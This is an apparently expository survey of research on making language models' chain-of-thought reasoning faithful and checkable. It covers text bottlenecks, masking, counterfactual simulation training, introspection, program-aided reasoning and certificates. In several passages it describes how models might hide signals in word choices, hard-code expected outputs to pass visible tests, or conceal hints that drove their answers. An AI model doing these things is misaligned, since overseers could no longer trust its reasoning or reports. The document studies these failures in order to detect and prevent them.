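A single model plays two roles. As the writer, u_θ, it reads the question q and writes a chain of thought c. As the answerer, π_θ, it reads c without q and gives a probability to the right answer a. Both roles use the same weights, θ. A frozen copy of the original model also writes a chain, c′, and gives its own probability, π′, to the right answer. The reward is

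R = ln π_θ(a | c) − ln π′(a | c′).

If the model in training gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, R is ln 8, or about 2.1. A chain can therefore get a higher reward by making the right answer more likely, even if the model would still choose a wrong one.

For each question, the model writes a batch of chains, and the algorithm compares each chain's reward with the batch average, as GRPO does. The frozen copy's term is the same for the whole batch, so it cancels out. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce chains that scored above average. It also adjusts the answerer directly to give the right answer a higher probability after reading those chains.

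Two constraints limit what the writer can put in a chain. One is a length cap of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The other is a penalty for drifting away from the frozen copy's ordinary text:

penalty = 0.1 · KL(u_θ ‖ u′),

where u′ is the frozen copy as a writer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two would write every text with equal probability and grows as they diverge. Viteri and colleagues expect the penalty to discourage private codes.

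The divergence penalty only weakly deters short codes. Suppose the frozen copy opens with "First" or "To begin" equally often, and the trained writer chooses between them to signal yes or no. This adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the divergence and so 0.07 to the penalty. If the signal raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 100%, it adds 0.69 to the reward (before the algorithm rescales rewards within the batch). But a writer that already had the answer would hardly need a code, since it could state the answer.

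Training changed the chains a great deal. Asked to add fifteen numbers, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B used up its tokens on advice about adding in groups. The trained model kept a running total (1 + 47 = 48, 48 + 35 = 83 and so on) until it reached 761, the correct sum.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
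| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Hiding the question made little difference on three of the tests but lowered accuracy by 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU. Part of that loss seems to come from the details of the training. When Viteri and colleagues stopped adjusting the answerer directly, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 62.2% with the question still hidden, and an unnormalised version of the training reached 62.8% on MMLU. The large gains over the untrained model come partly from the model learning to finish within the length cap.

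### Corrupted chains and other readers

Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the chains by damaging the chains in five ways, such as deleting tokens or replacing characters at random. They compared the model that answered without the question with one that still had it. On average, the damage lowered accuracy by 25 points more in the first model than in the second on ARC-Challenge, 11 more on SVAMP, 5 more on GSM8K and 4 more on MMLU.

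The design makes differences like these almost inevitable, since a model that can see the question can fall back on it when the chain is unreadable. The results on sums are more informative, because replacing a fifth of the characters made both models lose about half of their right answers. The model that could see the question therefore depended on its chain just as much as the other, as we would expect if models need written steps for a long calculation.

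Of these tests, randomly changing digits is the most like introducing a false step, because the text stays readable. On GSM8K, these changes reduced accuracy by 1.3 points less for the model that couldn't see the question than for the other model. This figure is a difference, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either model lost. But it doesn't suggest that hiding the question made the answers on GSM8K more sensitive to wrong numbers.

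Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K chains to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama's training went on, these models also assigned higher probability to the right answers when given its chains. GPT-2 is small and old, and is unlikely to decode a sophisticated private code, so the transfer is good evidence that the chains are in ordinary language. It is weak evidence that the reasoning is valid, because a chain can state the answer outright. One chain ends by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest, so GPT-2 can predict "108" without doing any arithmetic.

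### Hiding the question from each step

In Markovian training, the model that writes the reasoning has the question throughout, so it could reach an answer before writing anything. Some earlier systems also hid the question during part of the reasoning. *Selection-Inference* (2022) split each reasoning step between one model that selects statements and another that draws a conclusion from them. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) built a complete question-answering system on this idea and defined valid reasoning exactly.

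Let C be the set of statements supplied with the question. A step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the conclusion drawn from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement is either in C or the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s.

Suppose the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. Given this question, the selection model picks two statements, that a runway is a kind of pathway and that airports have runways. It picks them by label (such as "sent 3"), so it can't make up facts. The inference model receives only these statements and generates the conclusion that an airport runway is a kind of pathway. The next step combines this conclusion with the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion.

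After each step, another model, the halter, reads the question and the latest conclusion and decides whether the conclusion is enough to answer the question. If so, the halter picks the answer option closest to that conclusion, this time without the question in its input. If no conclusion is enough after a set number of steps, the system answers "Unknown".

Hiding the question from the inference model prevents it from fitting its conclusions to an answer. Creswell and Shanahan saw this problem in an earlier system, EntailmentWriter, whose final conclusion often helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the statements the system had selected.

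To test whether answers depended on the supplied statements, Creswell and Shanahan replaced them with statements from an unrelated problem. On one set of science questions, their system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 30.0% for a model that was given the question and wrote a whole proof before its answer. With distracting statements added, that model made up facts on 60% of problems, while their system did so on at most 1%.

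Creswell and Shanahan's system answers "Unknown" when its reasoning doesn't reach an answer, whereas an ordinary model would probably guess. When they excluded the "Unknown" answers, accuracy was nearly perfect on a set of logic puzzles, and 87.5% and 83.7% on two versions of the science questions.

The design guarantees that traces are connected, but not that they are valid. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from them. Another model scores partial traces and discards poor ones, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The system also needs someone to supply the relevant facts, which is rarely possible outside a test.

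*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied a related idea to questions without supplied facts. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers each in a separate context, which makes it harder for an existing bias towards one conclusion to affect the answers. Of the methods compared, this gave the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. Writing the smaller questions and answers in one continuous text gave faithfulness and accuracy between those of this method and an ordinary chain of thought. The experiments covered only one model and four tasks.

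### Training the answer to follow the reasoning

A designer can instead leave the question visible and train the model to rely on the reasoning. An experiment in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* illustrates why supplying the reasoning as an input isn't enough. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz trained a simulated agent to search a virtual building for a duck with a particular tag. The four ducks were in different rooms, and their tags occasionally changed places. As it moved, the agent also produced a message stating where it believed each tag was. The researchers trained these messages against the true locations.

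Feeding the message back into the agent had almost no effect on its behaviour. When the researchers replaced the message with a false one, the agent mostly ignored it, because its memory already held the information in the original message. Similarly, a language model that can see both the question and its own reasoning can ignore the reasoning and answer from the question directly.

To address this, Roy and colleagues erased the agent's memory at random moments during training, so that it had only the message to rely on. When they planted a false message after this training, the agent usually went to the room named in it. But they also reset the memory when they planted these messages, so the result doesn't establish how much the agent used its messages while its memory was intact. The method also requires the message to contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, which they consider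 unrealistic in more complex environments.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tried to increase this reliance in language models. They found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given reasoning altered to support a different answer. In mathematics, it often treated the altered steps as mistakes and then wrote correct steps.

Their system, FRODO, uses two small models. One learns to write reasoning, with training that favours correct chains over altered or irrelevant ones. The other reads the question x and a chain, and learns to answer. If r is a correct chain leading to the right answer y, and r′ is an altered chain leading to a wrong answer y′, two of its training losses are

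L₁ = −log P(y | x, r)

L₂ = −log P(y′ | x, r′).

A third loss encourages the model to score the right answer higher after r than after r′, by a set margin.

L₂ trains the model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning is wrong. This should reduce g, the chance that a flawed justification still leads to a right answer, and so make invalid reasoning a better sign that the answer is wrong. But the model also learns not to correct mistakes it might otherwise have caught.

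Paul and colleagues compared FRODO with a similar pair of models trained only on correct reasoning chains. With 770 million parameters per model, FRODO was about 5 points more accurate on each of four question-answering tests. In a larger version, altering the reasoning lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 32.2 points for the other pair. On another test, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. FRODO's answers therefore depended somewhat more on the reasoning, but it could still answer directly from the question.

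### Masking the question

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined training on altered reasoning with a restriction on what the model can see when it answers. They trained a single model on four kinds of example:

| Question | Reasoning | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Right |
| Original | Altered to support a wrong answer | That wrong answer |
| With a misleading cue added | Correct | Right |
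| Removed | Correct | Right |

The misleading cue is a sentence saying that an MIT professor believes a particular wrong answer. The model learns to write reasoning only from the first kind of example. From the others it learns only which answer should follow, so it doesn't learn to write the altered reasoning.

When the trained model answers, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question tokens. On multiple-choice tests, the answer options stay visible so that the model can match its conclusion to one of them.

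Wang and colleagues measured how often the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with dots, replaced it with an altered chain, or kept it and swapped the question for another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge:

| Method | Accuracy | Changed by dots | Changed by altered reasoning | Changed by a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
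| FRODO | 81.4% | 48.0% | 98.8% | 8.6% |
| CASE, training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 18.8% |
| CASE, mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| CASE, both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

The untrained model's answers rarely depended on its reasoning, but it nearly always switched when given an argument for a different answer. A model can therefore be very sensitive to planted arguments even when its own reasoning contributes little. The mask accounts for most of the increased reliance on the reasoning, and the training recovers the accuracy lost to the mask.

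Across three models and four tests, CASE always had the highest combined faithfulness score, on average 37% above the strongest competing method in each setting. Its average accuracy was about the same as theirs.

However, the mask doesn't force all the information through the words. The model has access to the question while it writes its reasoning, and the answer can draw on the internal state it forms at each token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these states may contain information about the question that isn't in the text.

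One of their tests suggests this matters. They normally mask only 80% of each yes-or-no question in StrategyQA, because the model needs to identify the statement it is judging. When they masked the whole question, swapping it while keeping the same written reasoning changed the answer 65% of the time, up from 23% with no mask. They attribute such effects to the missing statement. But random guessing between yes and no would change the answer only about half the time, so the hidden question probably still influenced the answer through the internal states.

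Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question, as in Markovian training. On an easier set of science questions, accuracy was 93.8% with deletion and 94.4% with the mask. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 37.4% of answers with deletion and 63.6% with the mask. They prefer the mask because of these results. But deletion leaves the model only the written reasoning and the answer options, so the mask's better scores can't mean that it ties the answer more closely to what a reader sees.

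### Changing how the model learns

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, let the model see the question both when it writes its reasoning and when it answers, in training and in use. They also keep the answer-based reward, and change only how the weights are updated after each batch of responses.

They tested four changes. The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the question while the algorithm computes the update. The gradient mask allows that attention but prevents the model from learning through it. A method called FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question in the direction that most increases the training loss, which makes the question less reliable to depend on. CoT Gradient allows only the tokens in the chain of thought to change the weights directly. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and bias b, it computes

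Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

Here m is 1 at positions in the chain and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and sg blocks the learning signal. The output is the usual XW + b, but only the formula's first term can change W.

In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the guess, even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. All four changes made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made it more accurate on problems where the guess was wrong.

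Mentioning a shortcut doesn't automatically help a reader find wrong answers. Suppose a model always copies the guess, always writes that it did, and is right 75% of the time. Every justification is invalid, so an answer with an invalid justification has a 25% chance of being wrong, the same as the base error rate.

In another experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to write programs that listed the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary training, the chain of thought described normal debugging. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the list of outputs appear in the chain far more often, while the gradient mask did not. Seeing the list there is a useful warning, because a program that only looks up known cases will generally fail on new ones.

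Jia and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient didn't reduce accuracy on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as after ordinary training. But when it followed one, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time, which gives the reader better evidence of the error. Under ordinary training, the hints that the model followed appeared in its reasoning less often as training went on.

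### What a text bottleneck guarantees

Once the question is removed, the model can't correct its answer by going directly from question to answer. The predictive value of invalidity is then 1 − g, where g is how often a flawed text still leads to the right answer.

The Markovian reward does not keep g low. Suppose the writer works out that the answer to the frog problem is 108 while still reading the question. It could then write that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds and the smallest 15, so the difference is 108. The answerer would copy 108 from the text, unaffected by the false steps, and the chain would earn its full reward despite the wrong arithmetic.

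Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could settle its answer early and write the justification afterwards. They consider this unlikely because of the length cap and the drift penalty, and because a model can't solve a hard problem while reading the question. The last reason is strong for a sum of fifteen numbers but much weaker for many MMLU questions, where the model may only have to recall a fact. The length cap doesn't help there, because stating an answer takes very few tokens.

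Copying is a risk in practice. Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning in multiple-choice tasks often contained the answer, and that the model trained only on correct chains learned to copy it. Wang and colleagues left the question visible for much of their training, partly because they feared a model forced to answer from the reasoning alone would learn to write chains that merely reveal the answer.

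Deleting any explicit statement of the answer before the answerer reads the chain, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured sufficiency, would be a partial remedy. The answerer would then have to complete at least the last step itself. Creswell and Shanahan's design goes further, because the model that draws each conclusion isn't shown the question. A false conclusion can still happen to match the right option. Viteri and colleagues left human checks of their chains to future work, so their results don't show how often an invalid chain led to a wrong answer.

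A broader objection is that models can't put all of their computation into words. They do a great deal of it while reading the question and producing each token of the reasoning. A model could use a faulty method in that unwritten computation, get the right answer this time and fail on a similar question later, with no sign of the fault in the text. On this view, reliable oversight has to include examining the model's internal states.

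Viteri and colleagues aim for "informativeness" rather than full faithfulness, meaning that the text has to contain only what is needed to produce the answer. This is a reasonable goal for many tasks. Someone checking a long sum needs the running totals, but doesn't need to know how the model recalled that 7 + 8 is 15.

Making the answer pass through the written reasoning helps a reader check the answer when the model and the reader need the same information. When a model adds fifteen numbers, it needs the running totals to reach the sum, and the reader can use them to check it. When a model gives the date of a treaty, it needs only the date, so a text bottleneck forces it to write down the date but not the reason a reader would need to believe it.

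## Training explanations to predict the model's behaviour

A text bottleneck restricts how a model can reach its answer. Another approach leaves this process unrestricted and trains the model to describe accurately what its answer depended on. For this training, researchers need a way to score descriptions without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Researchers usually train explanations to predict a model's behaviour by changing the question. A true explanation of a model's answer should help a reader predict what the model will answer when the input is different, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score was similar, but their observer predicted the model's answer to the original question.

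Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give an example with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the prompt, a woman who ate the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning, asks whether it was really a big deal. The options are yes and no, and the prompt ends with a hint that the user thinks the answer is no. The model answers no, but it answers yes when the researchers remove the hint.

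Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in passing but justified its answer by saying that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. A reader who believed this would expect the model to answer no without the hint too. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would otherwise answer yes, but was adjusting its response to fit the user's view. A reader can correctly predict from this that the model will answer yes without the hint.

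Always attributing the answer to the hint would not work either. If the model would have answered no without the hint, that explanation would lead the reader to the wrong prediction.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the reader is another language model, the simulator g. It receives the original question x, the model's reasoning r and answer y, and the changed question x′. It then predicts the model's answer to the changed question, y′. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right:

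F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise.

The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning r. If seeing r turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse, that example gets a weight of 5 in training. When the simulator predicts wrongly with r, an untrained copy of the model rewrites r, for instance to state that the hint decided the answer, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the versions that lead to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

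To change a question, Hase and Potts either added a hint to the original and removed it from the changed version, or had a language model write a related question, for example by swapping "most" for "least". They kept only the related questions on which the simulator and the model would choose different answers, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

For hints, they combined two rates into one score:

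G = √(recall · specificity).

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly attributes to something else. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, G rose by 31 to 48 points. Describing the test to a different model in its prompt, without training, raised its score by only about 11 points.

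Related questions were much harder, with gains of about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, some of the gain came from better reasoning. On the other two, the model's answers simply became more predictable, even to a simulator that couldn't see the reasoning. On MMLU there was no gain.

The training also did little for hints *against* an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. G rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Skill with hints didn't carry over to related questions, or vice versa. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the hint only in the changed question, so the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect its answer. The model guessed which kind of hint to discuss. This may explain the small gains on related questions, where the model can't easily anticipate what will change.

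The extra weight in the reward also rewards the model for following hints, not just for admitting that it did. Reasoning can correct the simulator's prediction only when that prediction would otherwise have been wrong, which happens mostly when a hint has changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models, but that higher weights could increase it. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

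### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can change its answers, so explanations based on its original behaviour may be out of date by the end of training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model's explanations describe its behaviour before or after training.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The correct explanations came from the original model's behaviour and stayed fixed. The training loss was

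L = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p).

The first term trains the model to give explanation e when asked about a question q. The second keeps the model's ordinary answers p close to the original model's answers p₀.

Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The explanation used in training is then "would change to B". Suppose also that, after training, the model answers B in both cases. If its explanation is that the answer would stay at B, this matches its current behaviour but not the original model's. The "self" score is the share of test explanations that exactly match the current model's behaviour, and the "original" score is the share that match the original model's.

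The self score was about 88% and the original score 78.5%. The gap comes entirely from questions on which the two models behave differently. On those questions, the explanation matched the current model 79% of the time. That figure was 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% for whether a model would refuse a request. Without explanation training, the original model explained its own behaviour correctly in only 14% to 18% of cases, even with a few examples in its prompt.

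Guo and colleagues tested whether the new model's behaviour was simply easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original model to explain it. The copy scored 78.5%, well below the new model's score for explaining itself.

The effect depended on limiting the change in behaviour. With λ at zero, the original score was higher. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% agreed, and both scores collapsed at 60%. But explanations taken entirely from another model, Llama 3.1 8B, also produced the effect while agreeing with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Random errors may do more damage than another model's consistent behaviour. Guo and colleagues say they can't yet fully explain when the effect occurs.

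They also found some evidence inside the model that the answer and the explanation are connected. Copying internal states from one question to another shifted both by similar amounts (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term). But they trained and tested each model on a single kind of task, in which there was an obvious candidate for what influenced the answer.

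### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

When a model makes a strange mistake in ordinary use, there is no planted hint to explain it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find the causes of such behaviour by experiment. It takes prompts from real conversations and collects many responses to each. Another model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour, then runs a series of tests, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

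In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat 10 as an upper limit.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the model's description of the range. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. They trained two models on questions about their own behaviour, roughly 37,000 for one and 40,000 for the other, then tested them on questions about hints, which the training had not targeted. The answer was yes in half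 of the test cases, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints on MMLU | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints on MMLU | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

The larger model rarely answered yes, even after training, so its accuracy understates how well its probabilities separated the two kinds of case. Both trained models did about as well as Opus on new CHIVE questions, including some from a different source of conversations.

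Part of the success on MMLU may come from knowing the subject rather than understanding the model's behaviour. The hints pointed to options at random, and answers the model would have given without the hint were more likely to be right. Someone who knew the subject could therefore do well by attributing every wrong answer to the hint. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped Opus.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of cases where it hadn't. On new CHIVE cases, the explanations helped weak simulators predict behaviour but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations often described effects confidently but incorrectly.

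### What models know about themselves

Before such training, models are bad at predicting which changes would alter their answers. Suppose a model rejects a loan application from someone earning £30,000 and would approve it at £34,000. If asked what would have led to approval, it could answer "an income of £100,000", which is true but almost useless, or "an income of £31,000", which is more informative but false. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found this trade-off in several models. When they weren't asked for the smallest change that would work, they proposed changes so large that they were bound to work. When they were asked for it, the change they proposed was often too small. The models didn't try to predict their own behaviour while reasoning, and telling them to do so made little difference.

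Training clearly helps, but a model could learn to predict itself as an outsider would, from many examples of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, then doing the same with data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither seemed to have special access to its own workings.

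*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role and trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, partly on questions generated by the CHIVE method. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of the behaviour than to a random case without it. The observer averaged 0.907 on tests such as detecting flattery and false claims to have run code, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers took as evidence that sharing the assistant's internal states helps. But a third outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the other two may have been poor monitors for other reasons.

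A reader who only wants a good prediction may not care whether it comes from special access. Access matters more when the conversation contains no evidence of the model's reasons, because an outside model then has much less to learn from.

### Accurate explanations of wrong answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat explanation training as one case of a broader goal, making a model's outputs consistent with one another. They suggest maximising

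L(θ) + λ · E[φ],

where φ is 0 when a set of outputs is consistent and −1 when it isn't. Here L stands for an ordinary training objective, such as matching correct answers. It is necessary because a model that answered B to every question, and accurately stated that it always answers B, would be perfectly consistent.

An explanation can likewise be faithful to the model's behaviour and still be invalid. For example, the model that classes spiders as insects may explain that they therefore have six legs. From this, a simulator can correctly predict that the model will also answer that a tarantula has six legs, so the explanation passes. A reader who knows that spiders are arachnids can use the explanation to reject the answer, but a reader who shares the mistake will find it convincing. One test in the observer study counted an answer as a lie if it differed from the model's normal answer,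 whether or not the normal answer was right.

A model's honest admission that it followed a hint is a stronger warning of a wrong answer when hints are wrong more often, as with the professor's guesses in Jia and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model would answer 90% of two-option questions correctly without hints, and that it switches to the hinted answer 40% of the time when a hint contradicts its own. Suppose also that a hint is equally likely to be right whether or not the model would have answered correctly without it.

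| | 80% of hints wrong | 5% of hints wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a hint turns a right answer wrong | 28.8% | 1.8% |
| Questions where a hint turns a wrong answer right | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Error rate among answers changed by a hint | 97% | 32% |
| Base error rate | 38% | 8% |

Hase and Potts made 80% of their hints point to wrong answers, as in the left-hand column, so an accurate admission would nearly always mean the answer was wrong. The right-hand column is closer to hints from a specialist. In that case, an error is still four times as likely as usual after an admission, because the admission shows that the model and the specialist would have disagreed. But a reader who rejected every such answer would throw out about two right answers for each wrong one.

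## Justifications that a program runs or a proof checker verifies

Even when an explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour, the reader has to judge whether it supports the answer. A computer can do part of this work if the model writes its justification in a formal language. The computer can run the justification as a program to produce the answer, or check it as a proof of an answer the model has already given.

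### Running the reasoning as a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's language model Codex translated each question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter ran it to get the answer. For mathematics, the programs were in Python, with English comments that broke the problem into smaller questions. Other tasks used Datalog, a language for logical rules, or a language for planning a robot's actions.

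In one question, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats doughnuts. What will be the difference in his weight after five weeks between the two options? Stripped of its comments, the model's program was:

lost = 1.25 · 5 = 6.25

gained = 1.75 · 5 = 8.75

answer = gained − lost = 2.5

The two changes go in opposite directions, so the right answer is 8.75 + 6.25 = 15 pounds. The interpreter ran the program with the wrong sign, so its answer was wrong. Anyone who notices the mistake can change the minus to a plus, run the program again and get 15.

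The interpreter never receives the question, and it follows the program exactly. If the program represents the question correctly, the answer must be right, so every wrong answer comes from a flawed program. In the earlier notation, w, the error rate among answers with valid justifications, is zero. The equation for the base error rate then reduces to b = v(1 − s), and the predictive value of invalidity is

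1 − s = b / v.

It falls below 100% only because some flawed programs give right answers. To find out how often this happens, Lyu and colleagues had people judge programs that had led to right answers. The judges found mistakes in 5% of the programs for mathematics problems and a third of those for StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

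Combining these figures with the system's accuracy gives a rough estimate of the predictive value.

| Share of all answers | Mathematics problems | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24% | 37% |
| Right, with a flawed program | 4% | 21% |
| Predictive value of invalidity | 86% | 64% |

The estimate assumes that a reader notices every flaw and that the reference answers are right. But 5 of 100 apparent errors on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, were mistakes in the reference answers. The StrategyQA figure is based on only about 33 programs.

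Comments in a program don't affect what the interpreter does, so a false comment above correct code doesn't change the answer. Leaving comments out barely changed accuracy on GSM8K (72.3% with them and 72.8% without). However, a reader who relies on the comments can miss an error in the code.

### Errors in the translation

Lyu and colleagues guarantee only that the answer follows from the program. How the model gets from the question to the program remains opaque. The model could compute the answer internally and write a program that just prints it, like the programs in Jia and colleagues' experiment that listed the expected outputs.

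One of their tests suggests that the model rarely settled on an answer before writing its program on GSM8K. When it had to predict the program's output itself, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. If it usually couldn't give the answer even after writing the program, it probably didn't have the answer beforehand. Accuracy didn't fall on the robot-planning task, so there the model may have settled on a plan first. Stronger models could do this more often, since GPT-4 answered 47% of GSM8K problems correctly without any written reasoning, compared with 20% for Codex.

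Most of the errors came from the translation. Of 100 wrong answers on GSM8K, the researchers attributed 49 to a wrong smaller question, 24 to code that failed to answer its smaller question, and 12 to misreadings like the one about Martin's weight. On a test about family relationships, the most common mistake was reversing a relation, such as writing "mother" instead of "daughter". A program with such a mistake usually runs without raising an error.

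*Logic-LM* (2023), which passes translated problems to logic solvers, guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the problem is formulated correctly. In the terms used here, that condition matters more for validity than for faithfulness, because the solver's answer still follows from a bad formulation but answers a different question.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that translation can lose information needed to solve the problem. It describes LINC, a system that translates each question several times and takes the majority answer. This should remove random errors, but not a misreading that recurs in most translations. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the formal constraints when a translated problem has no unique answer. The lack of a unique answer is at least detectable, but this check would miss the error in the program about Martin's weight,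 which gave exactly one, wrong answer.

### Certificates

A computer can also use a justification to check an answer from any source, instead of running the justification. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes algorithms that return a certificate with each output, meaning an easily checked proof that no bug has corrupted it. Mehlhorn's slides of the same title give the example of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program only reports whether this is possible. A certifying program also returns a colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of points. No colouring can exist if there is such a loop, because the colours would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of points.

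Another old example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, Euclid's algorithm takes two divisions:

212 = 1 · 159 + 53

159 = 3 · 53 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 53, so that is the answer. Rearranging the first line gives

212 · 1 + 159 · (−1) = 53,

and the pair (1, −1) is the certificate. To check the claim, a user confirms that 53 divides 212 (four times) and 159 (three times), and that the equation holds.

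These checks guarantee that the answer is right. Suppose the claimed answer for positive numbers p and q is a positive number y, with certificate (m, n). If the claim passes, y divides both p and q, and

m · p + n · q = y.

Let d be any number that divides both p and q. Then p = d · i and q = d · j for some whole numbers i and j, so

y = d · (m · i + n · j).

So d divides y and can't be larger than y. Every common divisor is therefore at most y, and since y is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest.

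False claims about the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can fail different checks. A claim of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. A claim of 106 could come with the certificate (2, −2), which satisfies the equation 212x + 159y = 106, but 106 doesn't divide 159. A claim of 1 passes the divisibility check, but it has no valid certificate because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

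The guarantee doesn't depend on where the answer came from. A pupil who copied 53 from a neighbour and found 1 and −1 by trial and error would still have a valid certificate. But a failed certificate is much less informative. If the pupil had given 2 and −1 instead, the check would fail because the combination equals 265, but 53 would still be the right answer.

### Models that prove their answers

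Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a model to supply such certificates. Their general framework is the interactive proof, in which a prover tries to show a checking program, the verifier, that an answer is right, sometimes over several rounds. Soundness here means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most ε, however powerful the prover. Completeness means that some honest prover can always get it to accept the right answer.

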